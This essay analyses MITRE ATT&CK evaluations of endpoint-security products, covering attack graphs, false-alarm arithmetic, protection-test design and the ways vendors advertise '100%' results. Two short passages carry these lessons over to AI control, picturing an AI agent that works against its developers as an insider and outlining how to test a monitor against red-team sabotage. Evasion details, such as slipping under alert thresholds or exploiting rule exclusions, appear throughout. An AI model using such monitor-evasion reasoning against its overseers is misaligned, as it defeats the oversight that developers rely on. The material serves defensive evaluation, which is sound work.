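MITRE lists an attack as a sequence of substeps, which does not show how one action made another possible. The researchers drew attack graphs of the 2022 scenarios to recover those links.

MITRE's *Operations Flow* describes the Wizard Spider scenario. An employee named Dorothy opens a Word document containing a macro (a small program inside the document). The macro downloads a malicious library (a file of code that other programs can load). The malware searches Dorothy's Outlook mail and finds a colleague's credentials, which the attacker uses to log in to a second machine. From there the attacker works towards the domain controller and finally encrypts the organisation's files.

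To build a graph, the researchers first set aside substeps that only describe a feature of the attack, such as encrypted traffic. Each remaining substep, which does something to a program or a file, became a point in the graph. The researchers then drew a line from one substep to another if the first started the program that carried out the second, or wrote a file that the second read.

They then kept only the points that a given product had recorded and counted the separate pieces they formed. The attack involved six machines, so a good record should form six pieces, one per machine. One machine ran Linux, so five was enough for products without Linux support. More pieces meant a chain of events had broken, and fewer meant a whole chain was missing.

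Twenty-five of the 30 products passed. Three of the five that failed supported Linux. Rapid7's record was split into 13 pieces, Cylance's into 11 and Cisco's into 10. The other two, Deep Instinct and ReaQta, did not support Linux, and their records were split into nine and six pieces.

This method distinguishes between misses that count equally toward visibility. During the attack, a Windows program called rundll32.exe loads the downloaded malicious library, and the later actions run from there. A product that misses this substep may still record those actions, but its record won't show where they came from. Earlier, Word loads a different library, and a product that misses this loses a detail, but the rest of the chain stays intact.

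Suppose an attack is a simple chain of ten substeps. A product that misses the last substep has a connected record of the first nine, while one that misses the fifth has two fragments, of four and five substeps. Both have 90% visibility. But an analyst who finds the second fragment cannot trace it back to Dorothy's document, and might clean up the later damage while leaving the original infection in place. The analyst also loses the context that would make the ordinary-looking actions suspicious.

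The figure of 25 in 30 is a generous estimate of what the products could do. A product can miss any number of substeps at the ends of a chain without splitting it into more pieces. More importantly, the researchers connected the events themselves, with the help of MITRE's published procedures. Their result shows that the records contained enough information to connect the events, but a customer needs the product to do so during an attack. The evidence that the products could do this is weaker. Screenshots of SentinelOne's product showed the chain as a graph, while those of Deep Instinct's showed nothing similar. The researchers also concluded from the protection tests that some products acted late despite having recorded a connected chain.

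### Using the results to plan a defence

Attacks with many steps also raise the question of where a defender should spend money. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question using the results of the 2018 round. It models an attack on an electricity company that begins with a phishing email, moves to an engineer's workstation and ends when the attacker is ready to take over the remote devices that control the grid. The model is a Markov chain, so the chance of each next event depends only on the stage the attacker has reached. If the defender detects the attacker at any stage, the attacker has to start again.

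The researchers estimated the probability of detecting each stage from MITRE's data. They set each substep's probability to the share of vendors that had detected it, so a substep detected by 6 of the 12 vendors got 50%, and they gave each stage the highest probability among its substeps. They then compared three defenders. The least capable could act only on known signs of malicious software, the next could also handle specific alerts, and the most capable could handle vague, general alerts as well. In one version of the attack, the attacker's chance of getting through undetected at the first attempt was about 80% against the least capable defender, 10% against the next and 6% against the most capable.

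The last figure comes from the defender's five chances to detect the attacker before the final stage, which had probabilities of 75%, 50%, 17%, 8% and 42%. Multiplying the probabilities of escape gives 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.92 × 0.58, or about 0.06. Detection in the final stage is excluded because the attacker has already got through by then.

Against a second version of the attack, the same defender let the attacker through about 20% of the time. Its detection rate was higher in the final stage, at 67% instead of 42%, but lower in most of the earlier stages. Outkin and colleagues conclude that spreading effort well across the stages may matter more than making one stage much harder for the attacker.

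That advice is sensible, but the method behind the percentages is doubtful. If half of the vendors detected a substep, some customers own a product that detects it and others own one that does not, so they do not each have a 50% chance of detecting it. The multiplication also treats the stages as independent. If an attack has two stages and 6 of 12 products detect each, multiplying gives the attacker a 25% chance of escaping both. But the attacker would escape at half of the customers if the same six products missed both stages, and at none if each product missed exactly one. MITRE publishes results by product, so a modeller could use the actual combinations instead of averages.

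The model also assumes, optimistically, that every detection ends the attack. An alert would not end the attack if nobody read it, and the defender who is assumed to be able to act on every vague alert would have to read a great many.

### Why a technique is too coarse a unit

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* reports that every product in the Carbanak and FIN7 round recorded a technique called Archive Collected Data. In the Wizard Spider and Sandworm round, only one of 30 products did, and it logged the event without flagging it. It is very unlikely that 29 products lost the ability to record the technique within two years, and the paper attributes the difference to a change of procedure.

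ATT&CK's entries explain how this can happen. MITRE's *Archive Collected Data* (2020) defines the technique as compressing or encrypting stolen data before sending it out, which an attacker can do with a utility, a library or a custom method. A utility such as 7-Zip runs as a separate program. MITRE notes in the entry on libraries that an attacker can instead build a compression library into the malware, so no separate program needs to start. A product that looks for the launch of 7-Zip would detect the first procedure but miss the second.

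Defenders who know about this problem still find it hard to solve. *Archive Collected Data*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examines an existing rule that raised an alert when someone used a particular PowerShell command to compress files in a folder named "Temp". An attacker could avoid it by using another folder or tool. The improved rule covers several common tools and raises an alert after five or more uses within ten minutes, because office workers rarely create archives that fast. It is clearly better, but it still works from a list of tools, so malware with its own compression code would escape it. An intruder who made four archives and then waited would also escape it.

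Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, found further reasons to distrust coverage by technique. They studied the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. Each product had rules for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. In the two products whose vendors assign risk scores to their rules, only about a quarter of the techniques had a high-risk rule, the kind analysts are more likely to act on. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often because the technique has no effective method of detection or takes place outside the customer's computers. A vendor that aimed for 100% coverage would therefore have to add rules of little use.

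The labels are also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues identified 37 threats, such as particular malware families and hacking groups, that at least two of the products had rules for. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that finds the internet address for a domain name. Elastic's label meant the attacker was controlling the machine, and Splunk's meant the attacker was stealing data. Both labels were reasonable, but anyone comparing coverage would credit the two products with different abilities.

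Even an accurate label can go out of date. When a rule causes too many false positives, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, which exempts some harmless program or user. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced exclusions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

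One of the rules detects programs that read the memory of lsass.exe, as in the earlier credential-dumping example. In 2021 a maintainer exempted another Windows program, identified by its location in a protected system folder. That exclusion is fairly safe, because an attacker would need high privileges to put malware there. But for 64.1% of the exclusions that refer to a file's path, malware without special privileges could qualify by using a suitable file name. Each exclusion makes a rule detect less, while the rule's technique label can stay the same. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran accept that individual exclusions are usually justified, because analysts stop paying attention to a rule that mostly produces false alarms. They also found that exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for its technique.

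The obvious alternative is to count procedures, since both attackers and detection rules work at that level. This makes a result easier to interpret, but it doesn't show what percentage of all possible procedures a product detects. Virkud and colleagues point out that a technique may have an unlimited number of them. A tester can report that a product detected eight of the ten procedures in a test, but nobody knows how many more there are.

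A developer who wants to claim that a monitor detects a category of sabotage, such as weakening security settings, has the same problem. The developer would also need to define "procedure", because renaming a file hardly creates a new one, while replacing a utility with a library does. It might work to treat two attacks as different procedures when they leave different traces for the monitor to examine. The developer could then list the procedures the red team tried, with the detection rate for each and the false-positive rate on ordinary work. How many procedures, and how varied, would a red team have to try before the claim could cover the whole category?

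## Detection, prevention and false alarms

Customers want security software to stop intruders without interrupting legitimate work, but blocking and false alarms are harder to measure than detection. A block changes the attack the testers are trying to observe, and the number of false alarms depends on how much harmless activity the testers include.

### Why one test cannot measure both

A detection test lets the attack finish, so every product faces every substep and readers can compare the results line by line. A protection test normally ends at the first successful block. Suppose products A and B both block a malicious attachment at the second of ten steps. A could also have stopped password theft at step six and file encryption at step nine, but B could have stopped neither. The two products get identical results, and a customer will discover the difference only when an attacker uses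 an attachment that neither product recognises.

*Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7*, from the South Korean vendor AhnLab, describes a 2025 test in which the intruder downloaded Snaffler.exe, a publicly available tool for searching drives and shared folders. AhnLab's antivirus software blocked the file because it matched a signature, a stored pattern that identifies a known file. In another test the product stopped a script in the same way. Such blocks protect customers, but an intruder could run the same search with an unfamiliar program. The test ended when the product recognised the file, so it doesn't show whether the product would have stopped that search.

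A detection test has the opposite weakness. It shows what the product would have reported to an analyst, but not whether the product or the analyst would have stopped the attack in time.

Early blocks also make protection results easy to misread. VectorCertain's *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks* (2026), a press release from a company with a rival product, reports that no product in the 2025 round blocked more than 31% of the attackers' actions. It lists CrowdStrike's product as one of the two best. CrowdStrike's *5 Things to Know About the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* claims 100% protection in the same round. The most likely explanation is that VectorCertain counted substeps and CrowdStrike counted attacks. A product that stops a 13-substep attack by blocking one substep scores 7.7% by the first count and 100% by the second. The press release gives this same figure,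 7.7% or one substep out of 13, as the best result in the cloud test.

According to AhnLab, MITRE's scoring is pass or fail, and a product passes if it blocks the attack before any impact. This is fairer than scoring products by their share of substeps, but a product that blocks the attack at once gets the same mark as one that blocks it at the last moment.

### The nine protection tests of 2022

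The Wizard Spider and Sandworm round shows how much the timing can vary. Twenty-two of the 30 vendors took its protection tests, and *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* compiled the results.

| Test | Content | Products that blocked the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Word document installs malware, which then looks for passwords in Outlook | 21 of 22 |
| 2 | The intruder logs in with a stolen password, installs malware and steals encrypted credentials | 21 of 22 |
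| 3 | Piece of a longer attack: a change to the Windows registry (the system's settings database) that preserves the intruder's access | 16 of 22 |
| 4 | Piece of the same attack: copying of the C drive and the registry | 12 of 22 |
| 5 | Piece of the same attack: actions that resemble an administrator's work | 15 of 22 |
| 6 | Piece of the same attack | 20 of 22 |
| 7 | Linux | 9 of 17 |
| 8 | Windows | 20 of 22 |
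| 9 | Windows | 18 of 22 |

For test 1, the researchers set the baseline at the moment when the malicious intent had become evident, which they judged to be when Word downloaded and ran files. Nineteen products had blocked the attack by then, most of them as soon as the document opened. Two more blocked it later, and one never did.

Test 2 began with a remote login, which is normal in most companies. The intruder then downloaded a program, ran it and connected it to an outside server. Only half of the products blocked the attack at that stage. Nearly all the others blocked it only when the intruder was collecting information about the system. Tests 1 and 2 have the same blocking rate, but the intruder got further in test 2 before many products reacted.

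Tests 3 to 6 show how products perform with less context. In the detection test, the four pieces of activity used in these tests formed one continuous attack on a single machine. For the protection tests, MITRE ran each piece separately. In test 4, a product therefore faced only the copying of the C drive and of the registry, without the suspicious events that had led up to them. Ten of the 22 products let both actions through. The researchers conclude that isolated steps do not provide enough confidence for products to respond.

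That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the cause. The researchers note that tests 3, 4 and 5 used stealthier methods than the others. MITRE also cut test 6 out of the same attack, and 20 products blocked it, so a lack of context cannot be the whole explanation. A cleaner experiment would run each piece twice, once alone and once after the earlier steps, with blocking switched off until the piece began. This would also solve the problem of early blocks, since every product would face every piece.

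The researchers also infer that the products learned nothing from test 2, because the intruder used similar tools on a different machine in test 3 and fewer products blocked it. This would be a real weakness in a company's network, where an attack on one machine should lead to better protection for the others. The criticism is fair only if the set-up let the products keep their records from one test to the next.

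### Why a product may wait

Some of the delay came from poor records. For instance, only about 64% of products recorded the third step of test 2. But most of the products that acted late had recorded a connected chain of events, and acted on it only after more evidence had accumulated.

They may have had a good reason, because attacks are rare. Suppose a product checks a million actions, ten of them harmful, and flags 99% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

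- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The product correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless actions, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are still false. If it blocked every action it flagged, it would interrupt legitimate work a thousand times to stop ten attacks. The next table shows the results for the same million actions at different values of the two rates.

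| Harmful actions detected | Harmless actions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

Perfect detection barely changes the result, while each tenfold cut in false positives changes it a great deal.

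The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while overlooking the rarity of the event. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to computer security. Its example is a hypothetical small network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detection system flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

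These rates matter because they affect how people respond to alarms. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on the staff who watch for intrusions and turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson also recalls old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

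Axelsson's figures for the network were assumptions, and a modern product groups related records before classifying them, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. But a low error rate can still produce many false alarms. Microsoft, writing about the 2024 round, says that programs may open the files of Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, well over 400 times an hour, even on an idle machine. At that rate, a rule that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those events would raise about ten false alarms a day on each Mac.

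Waiting for a second signal can greatly reduce false alarms. If another check with the same accuracy were applied to the 9.9 true and 1,000 false alarms from the first calculation, about 9.8 true alarms and one false alarm would remain, so more than 90% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. In practice, an administrator's unusual script may well trigger both, so the real gain is smaller.

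*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses the choice in terms of cost. A defender who acts on every signal bears the cost of many false alarms, while one who ignores the signals gets no benefit from the system. The paper therefore analyses policies under which the defender waits for further signals before responding. A late block in MITRE's test may likewise come from a setting that suits most customers most of the time.

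How long a product can safely wait before acting depends on what the intruder can do in the meantime. A delay does little harm while the intruder is listing folders, but a lot once the intruder starts encrypting them. A single threshold for the whole attack is therefore crude, and a blocking rate does not show whether the product used a better method.

### Background noise and alert counts

Before 2024 a vendor could avoid this trade-off in the test because alerting on everything was not penalized. WithSecure, a Finnish vendor, describes the earlier rounds as "zero-noise lab environments". According to Palo Alto Networks, the 2024 round included 20 harmless checks in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase, all imitating normal business activity. Some closely resembled the attacks. Forrester notes that MITRE used AppleScript, a scripting language on Macs, to generate harmless noise,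 although ATT&CK lists its use as an attack technique.

William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, and that certain vendors had detected 100% of the attack with a false-positive rate of 90%. Alerts from such a product barely help to distinguish attacks from harmless activity.

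The number of alerts also varied widely. Forrester found that one vendor's product issued more than a million across three scenarios, while a few products issued fewer than 10 per attack and still gave full visibility. The number of high- or critical-severity alerts alone ranged from under 10 to over 5,000. An analyst who spent one minute on each of 5,000 alerts would need more than 80 hours.

Forrester has also converted the alert volumes into storage costs, assuming that the LockBit attack hits 10,000 machines, each alert takes up one kilobyte and storage costs $0.30 per gigabyte. The total ranges from less than a cent to about $471. These costs correspond to two alerts per machine for the quietest product and about 157,000 for the noisiest. Even the highest cost is trivial for a company of that size, so the analysts' time is a better reason to care about alert volume.

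A single outlier can distort vendors' comparisons of alert counts. ThreatDown's *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation results* compares the company's 504 alerts with an average of more than 60,520 across the 19 vendors, which implies a total of about 1.15 million. If Forrester and ThreatDown were counting the same alerts, one product produced over a million of them, and the other 18 averaged about 8,000 at most. ThreatDown's figure is still low, but most of the contrast comes from a single competitor, so a median would have been more informative.

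A low alert count is not good in itself either, because a product that detects nothing has the lowest count. ESET, a Slovak vendor, defends a middle course. Its product kept alert volume low in 2024 but missed some substeps, and the company argues that detecting most of them would have told an analyst little or nothing. ESET is excusing its own result, but the argument fits the arithmetic above, since an alert on a common and usually harmless event can take more attention than it is worth.

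Forrester hoped that the noise would make it harder for vendors to set their products to alert on everything. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that some vendors did so anyway, with settings that no real security team could tolerate. The two accounts are compatible because the new measures expose the tactic to anyone who reads the false-positive results, but a vendor can still advertise its detection rate alone.

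### What a clean result can prove

Several vendors have advertised that their products produced no false positives. Microsoft reported none for 2024, and Cynet says its product combined full protection and visibility with no false positives that year. These are good results, but 50 checks are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A product that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions would still have a 61% chance of passing all 50. To show with 95% confidence that a product flags fewer than one harmless action in 100,000, roughly the rate that Axelsson's example requires, testers would need about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

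MITRE's checks are also an unusual sample of harmless activity. If the testers pick harmless actions that look like attacks, a product may make more mistakes on them than in normal use. The checks can identify a product that flags nearly everything, but a customer would have to run the product on its own network to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

In 2025 MITRE added a more direct check on blocking. According to Forrester, the round had seven protection tests. Five covered credential theft, movement from an unmanaged device to a managed one, the first execution of malware, its spread between machines, and an attack on the AWS account. The sixth concerned login systems, and the seventh contained only harmless activity. The right response to the seventh was to do nothing, but products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of the activity.

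The table combines Forrester's account of the 2025 round with what the vendors say about themselves. A dash means that neither gives a figure.

| Vendor | Alerts per detection scenario | Named by Forrester for blocking harmless activity | Vendor's own claim about false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhnLab | – | No | About 90% accuracy on harmless substeps |
| CrowdStrike | A handful | No | Zero false positives |
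| Cybereason | A handful | Yes | Zero false positives |
| Cynet | – | Yes | – |
| ESET | A handful | No | – |
| Sophos | Hundreds | Yes | – |
| Trend Micro | Hundreds | No | – |

Cybereason claims "100% accuracy with zero false positives" for the round in which Forrester lists it among the three. Both statements can be true if Cybereason counted only the detection tests, but a customer would still object to having a legitimate program blocked. Cynet reported a clean record in 2024 but blocked harmless activity a year later, so one clean round is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

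AhnLab is more open about its result. An accuracy of about 90% means that its product reported roughly one harmless substep in ten as a threat, yet the company takes the figure to indicate that normal activities generated no threat alerts. The product blocked nothing in the protection test that contained only harmless activity, so its false alarms would have taken up an analyst's time without interrupting anyone's work.

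Some products showed a handful of alerts and others showed hundreds, partly because they present alerts differently. Forrester says the products with few alerts did not necessarily detect less, because they merged related alerts into a single case. Many of the alerts from Sophos and Trend Micro were of medium or low severity, and the products may hide some of those from the user. MITRE has encouraged merging by shifting its detection tests towards fewer alerts with more context. Merging saves time only if the product groups the right events, because an analyst who closes a case dismisses everything in it.

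### Actions that a product should not block on their own

MITRE introduced short attack sequences in 2024 to address the problem of early blocks. ESET counts ten protection tests in that round. Each began after an assumed break-in, so a product good at stopping malicious attachments could no longer succeed on that strength alone. Booth told CyberScoop that nobody should assume a product will always block the first piece of activity. Many products struggled with the later stages, partly because ransomware can resemble ordinary file encryption.

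Microsoft strongly objected that the tests began with a highly privileged user and programs that carried a trusted digital signature, and that MITRE ran the steps "in isolation without adequate context". Microsoft's software observes privileged users running signed programs on thousands of machines a day. The company said it would not follow the test's recommendations because doing so would cause outages for its customers.

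Forrester agrees with part of Microsoft's argument and, unlike Microsoft, was not defending its own product. In one of the 2024 tests, the intruder packed files into an archive and sent them out with rclone, a legitimate program for copying files, as employees also do. Forrester calls it unrealistic to expect a product to block every sequence of actions. It adds that the test left out other defences, such as restricting what an account may do or adjusting the product as it learns a company's habits.

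The tests are still useful despite this objection. Real intruders do take over privileged accounts, and a product may lack context in real use too, for example because the break-in happened on an unmanaged device. The product then faces much the same fragment of an attack that MITRE presented, and its customer would want to know what happens next. But Microsoft's argument does weaken the case for counting every missing block as a failure.

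Scoring would be fairer if the red team carried out each attack as an intruder and someone else, acting as an administrator with a legitimate reason, carried out the same steps. A product would get credit only if it blocked the intruder and left the administrator alone. Sophos describes something close to this in the 2025 detection scenario, where the intruder and a legitimate administrator ran several of the same commands. The commands alone weren't evidence of an attack, but the intruder's stood out because they came from a remote session with an external address and were rare on that machine.

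Sometimes a malicious action and its harmless twin look identical, which is apparently why MITRE dropped its 2025 test of the trust settings between login systems. The published results for that test are blank, as Forrester notes, so they support no conclusion about the products. VectorCertain nevertheless presents the blanks as a blocking rate of 0% for all nine vendors that took the protection tests, and concludes that the entire industry cannot stop attacks on login systems.

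MITRE was right not to score a test that had no agreed correct answer. But the attack is serious, because an intruder who controls those settings may be able to log in as a legitimate user. MITRE could have published, without a score, how the products responded to the attack and to a similar change made by an administrator. If they responded the same way to both, buyers would know they need a different safeguard, such as requiring a second person to approve the change. That would slow down every legitimate change, but it doesn't depend on distinguishing legitimate changes from attacks.

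The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense is working on part of this problem. Its 2026 programme includes applying its methods for "ambiguous techniques" to insiders, so that organisations can tell malicious uses of common behaviour from harmless ones. Insiders are especially hard to detect because they use their own accounts and usual computers, whereas an intruder with a stolen password may log in from an unfamiliar place.

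An AI agent that works against its developers would resemble that employee, because its ordinary job gives it access and a reason to use it. A control evaluation therefore has to measure, in the same set-up, how many hostile actions the monitor flags, how soon something stops the agent, how much harm the agent does by then, and how much legitimate work the safeguards delay or block. Combining these into one score would require deciding how many hours of lost work are as bad as a stolen model, and any such figure would be arbitrary. Evaluators could instead set a limit on the disruption a developer will tolerate, then compare the safeguards that stay within it by the worst harm an agent manages to do.

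## Results without rankings: what vendors, analysts and buyers did with them

MITRE publishes enough data to compare every product in a round, but it has always declined to compare them itself. In *ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE Engenuity told vendors considering the Wizard Spider and Sandworm round that there would be "no scores, rankings, or ratings". Vendors, analysts and journalists have compared the products instead, and their conclusions often conflict.

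### Why MITRE does not rank products

MITRE does not rank the products partly because they work differently. According to MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, the staff work with each vendor independently and evaluate how it approaches detection "in their own way". One vendor may want its product to record everything for analysts to search, while another wants it to raise a few well-explained alerts. A ranking would have to favour one of these aims. MITRE also argues that buyers differ. When it released the 2025 results, it said they would help organisations determine which products fit their specific needs.

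MITRE also describes the evaluation as unbiased feedback that shows vendors their products' limitations and motivates them to improve. Vendors would probably be less willing to have those limitations published if the results could also rank them last.

These are good reasons, since the reanalysis of the early rounds showed that the same results can put either of two products first, depending on the metric. But MITRE does not always describe the programme in a way that fits these reasons. Trifiletti quotes Wen Masters, MITRE's vice president of cyber technologies, comparing the evaluations to the certifications that builders earn by meeting safety standards. Unlike those certifications, the evaluations have no pass mark, so every vendor that enters can say that MITRE evaluated its product, however badly the product did.

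### How a product can score 20 out of 20

The Carbanak and FIN7 round had 20 steps, ten for each group, which MITRE divided into 174 substeps. When the results came out in 2021, CrowdStrike announced "100% detection coverage", on the grounds that its product had raised actionable alerts in each of the 20 steps.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* compares this claim with the substep results. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of the 174 substeps, but the researchers say it raised no alarm for 88 of those, which means it flagged 64. Their figure of 46.2% for the product's analytic coverage implies that it flagged about 70. Either one of the figures is slightly off or the researchers calculated them on different bases. The difference matters little here, because the product flagged only 37% to 40% of all 174 substeps on either figure.

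CrowdStrike counts a step as detected if the product raises an alert at any point during that step, and the average step has 8.7 substeps. CrowdStrike could therefore report 100% and a stricter reader 40% from the same data, without either making an arithmetic error.

Suppose that every step has 8.7 substeps, and that a product flags each substep half of the time, independently of the others. Then:

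- Chance of missing a whole step: 0.5^8.7 ≈ 0.0024
- Chance of flagging something in all 20 steps: (1 − 0.0024)^20 ≈ 0.95

So a product that misses half of the attack would have about a 95% chance of a perfect score. The table shows the same calculation for other products.

| Share of substeps flagged | Chance of an alert in any given step | Chance of scoring 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 5% |
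| 30% | 96% | 40% |
| 40% | 99% | 79% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A product with a rate of 40%, roughly CrowdStrike's, would get a perfect score about four times in five. The step count can identify a very weak product, but it can hardly distinguish a mediocre one from an excellent one.

The table's assumptions make a score of 20 out of 20 look somewhat easier to get than it is. Real steps vary in length, and a product can easily miss all of a step that has only two or three substeps. Misses also tend to cluster, because a product that overlooks one use of a tool will probably overlook the next.

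CrowdStrike also had a reason to count steps. It said that its product combined weak signals into a small number of incidents, which reduced alerts by 90%, and that analysts have no time to sift through spurious alerts. One good alert per step may well be enough for an analyst to find the intruder. The company stated the total number of substeps and complained about vendors that claim a "win" by choosing criteria such as the most detections. But it didn't say how many substeps its own product had flagged, which a reader would need to know to judge the 100% figure.

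SentinelOne also claimed 100% in the same round. Its *MITRE ATT&CK Framework (Engenuity)* says the company was the only one with 100% visibility on both Windows and Linux, and its product also had full visibility in the reanalysis. SentinelOne's figure meant its product had recorded the whole attack, while CrowdStrike's meant its product had raised an alert somewhere in each step. A buyer who saw only the two percentages would have thought the results were equal.

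### Several winners in every round

In 2022 at least three vendors could present themselves as the best in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Techzine reports that only SentinelOne claimed 108 of 109 detections, an analytic coverage of 99%, when the average was about 75%. CrowdStrike advertised 100% prevention. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations?* (2022) named Cybereason the winner, for what it called the best results in the history of the evaluations. The article said this involved no spin, and it also recommended a Cybereason webinar. TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025) describes a yearly ritual in which every well-known vendor finds some way to claim victory.

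The 2023 claims are harder to reconcile. Techzine says that only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft reached 100% by counting any detection, including substeps for which their products had only telemetry. But CrowdStrike claimed that its product had identified the tactic and technique on all 143 substeps, which would leave none with telemetry alone. Both accounts could be right if Techzine used results from before the retests and CrowdStrike used results from after. A buyer would have had to check MITRE's data to find out.

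SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) notes that vendors avoided the outright declarations of victory of earlier years, but several still advertised 100% in particular categories. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, with a chart showing coverage after MITRE had completed all the runs. Sophos's 100% came from the configuration-change run and included technique detections for 86 of 90 attacker actions. Cybereason also claimed 100% and says its product needed no configuration changes. If so, its result met the strictest standard of the three, but the percentage alone doesn't show that.

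| Round | Vendor | Claim | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbanak and FIN7 | CrowdStrike | 100% detection coverage | Steps with at least one alert |
| Carbanak and FIN7 | SentinelOne | 100% visibility | Substeps recorded |
| 2022 | SentinelOne | 99% analytic coverage | Substeps flagged |
| 2022 | CrowdStrike | 100% prevention | Results of the protection tests |
| 2023 | Palo Alto Networks | Perfect score | Substeps flagged |
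| 2023 | CrowdStrike | 100% coverage | Substeps with tactic and technique, by its own account |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike | 100% detection | Detections after all runs |
| 2025 | Sophos | 100% detection | Detections in the configuration-change run |
| 2025 | Cybereason | 100% detection | Detections without configuration changes, by its own account |

After the 2024 round, Forrester warned buyers not to trust any vendor that claimed 100%. It said such a vendor was probably showing only its favorable results, using settings that would be impractical in a real company, or treating the evaluation as a competition instead of a chance to improve its product. The warning fits CrowdStrike's claim about 20 steps, since the company picked the unit that gave the best result. It is too sweeping to apply to SentinelOne's 108 of 109, a strong result in the most obvious unit. But MITRE did not count false positives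 in 2022, so its results don't show whether SentinelOne's settings would have raised too many false alarms for daily use.

VectorCertain has used Forrester's warning as marketing, quoting it in a 2026 press release announcing that its own product blocked 100% of attacks in 14,208 tests. The company acknowledges that it ran those tests itself. It also claims a false-positive rate of 0%, based on 13 legitimate uses of system tools. A product that wrongly blocked one legitimate action in five would still have about a 5% chance of allowing all 13.

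MITRE dropped the identity test, so no vendor received a score on it, but VectorCertain claimed in its press release that every vendor scored zero. It could easily have checked, because CrowdStrike had stated three months earlier that MITRE discarded the test for all vendors. VectorCertain explained the zeros by arguing that an attacker who abuses login systems leaves no traces for an endpoint sensor to find.

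### What buyers and analysts could do with the data

Few buyers can check such claims. Forrester reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, because there is a lot of data and MITRE has not said which outcomes indicate better performance. Chelmo, who works in marketing at the security company Exabeam, thinks many customers accept what vendors say. The raw data file was inaccessible when Chelmo wrote about the 2025 results, a month after their release. Without guidance from MITRE, Chelmo says, each vendor interprets the data in its own way, as people do with the inkblots in a Rorschach test.

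Much of the independent interpretation comes late. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* appeared in 2024 but covers no round after 2022. Forrester commented on the 2024 results when they came out but said its detailed report would take some months. But CrowdStrike published its account of the 2025 round, with charts, on the day MITRE released the results. Participating vendors have a head start because they help to produce the results.

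As a simple remedy, Chelmo proposes that MITRE hold a webcast on the day of release to present its own official findings. Chelmo also advises buyers to look for technique detections, delays and configuration changes themselves, and then to try the product on their own network. This is sound advice, but companies with the time and staff to follow it are the ones that need MITRE's help least.

### Testers that give a verdict

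AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, does decide which products are good enough. Its Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) test evaluates how products counter complex, multi-stage attacks (AV-Comparatives, *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025*, 2025). Eleven of 14 products passed in 2026 (AV-Comparatives, *Toughest Test Yet*, 2026). DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that the test used 50 attack scenarios and that the 11 products earned the top certificate with combined scores of at least 92%.

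A certificate is easy to understand, and a vendor cannot make it look better by reporting the result in a different unit. But if the threshold is 92%, products that score 92% and 99% get the same certificate, while one that scores 91% gets none, although it may be almost as good as the one that scored 92%. The tester also has to justify the threshold to buyers, which requires an argument about how much harm the remaining 8% could do.

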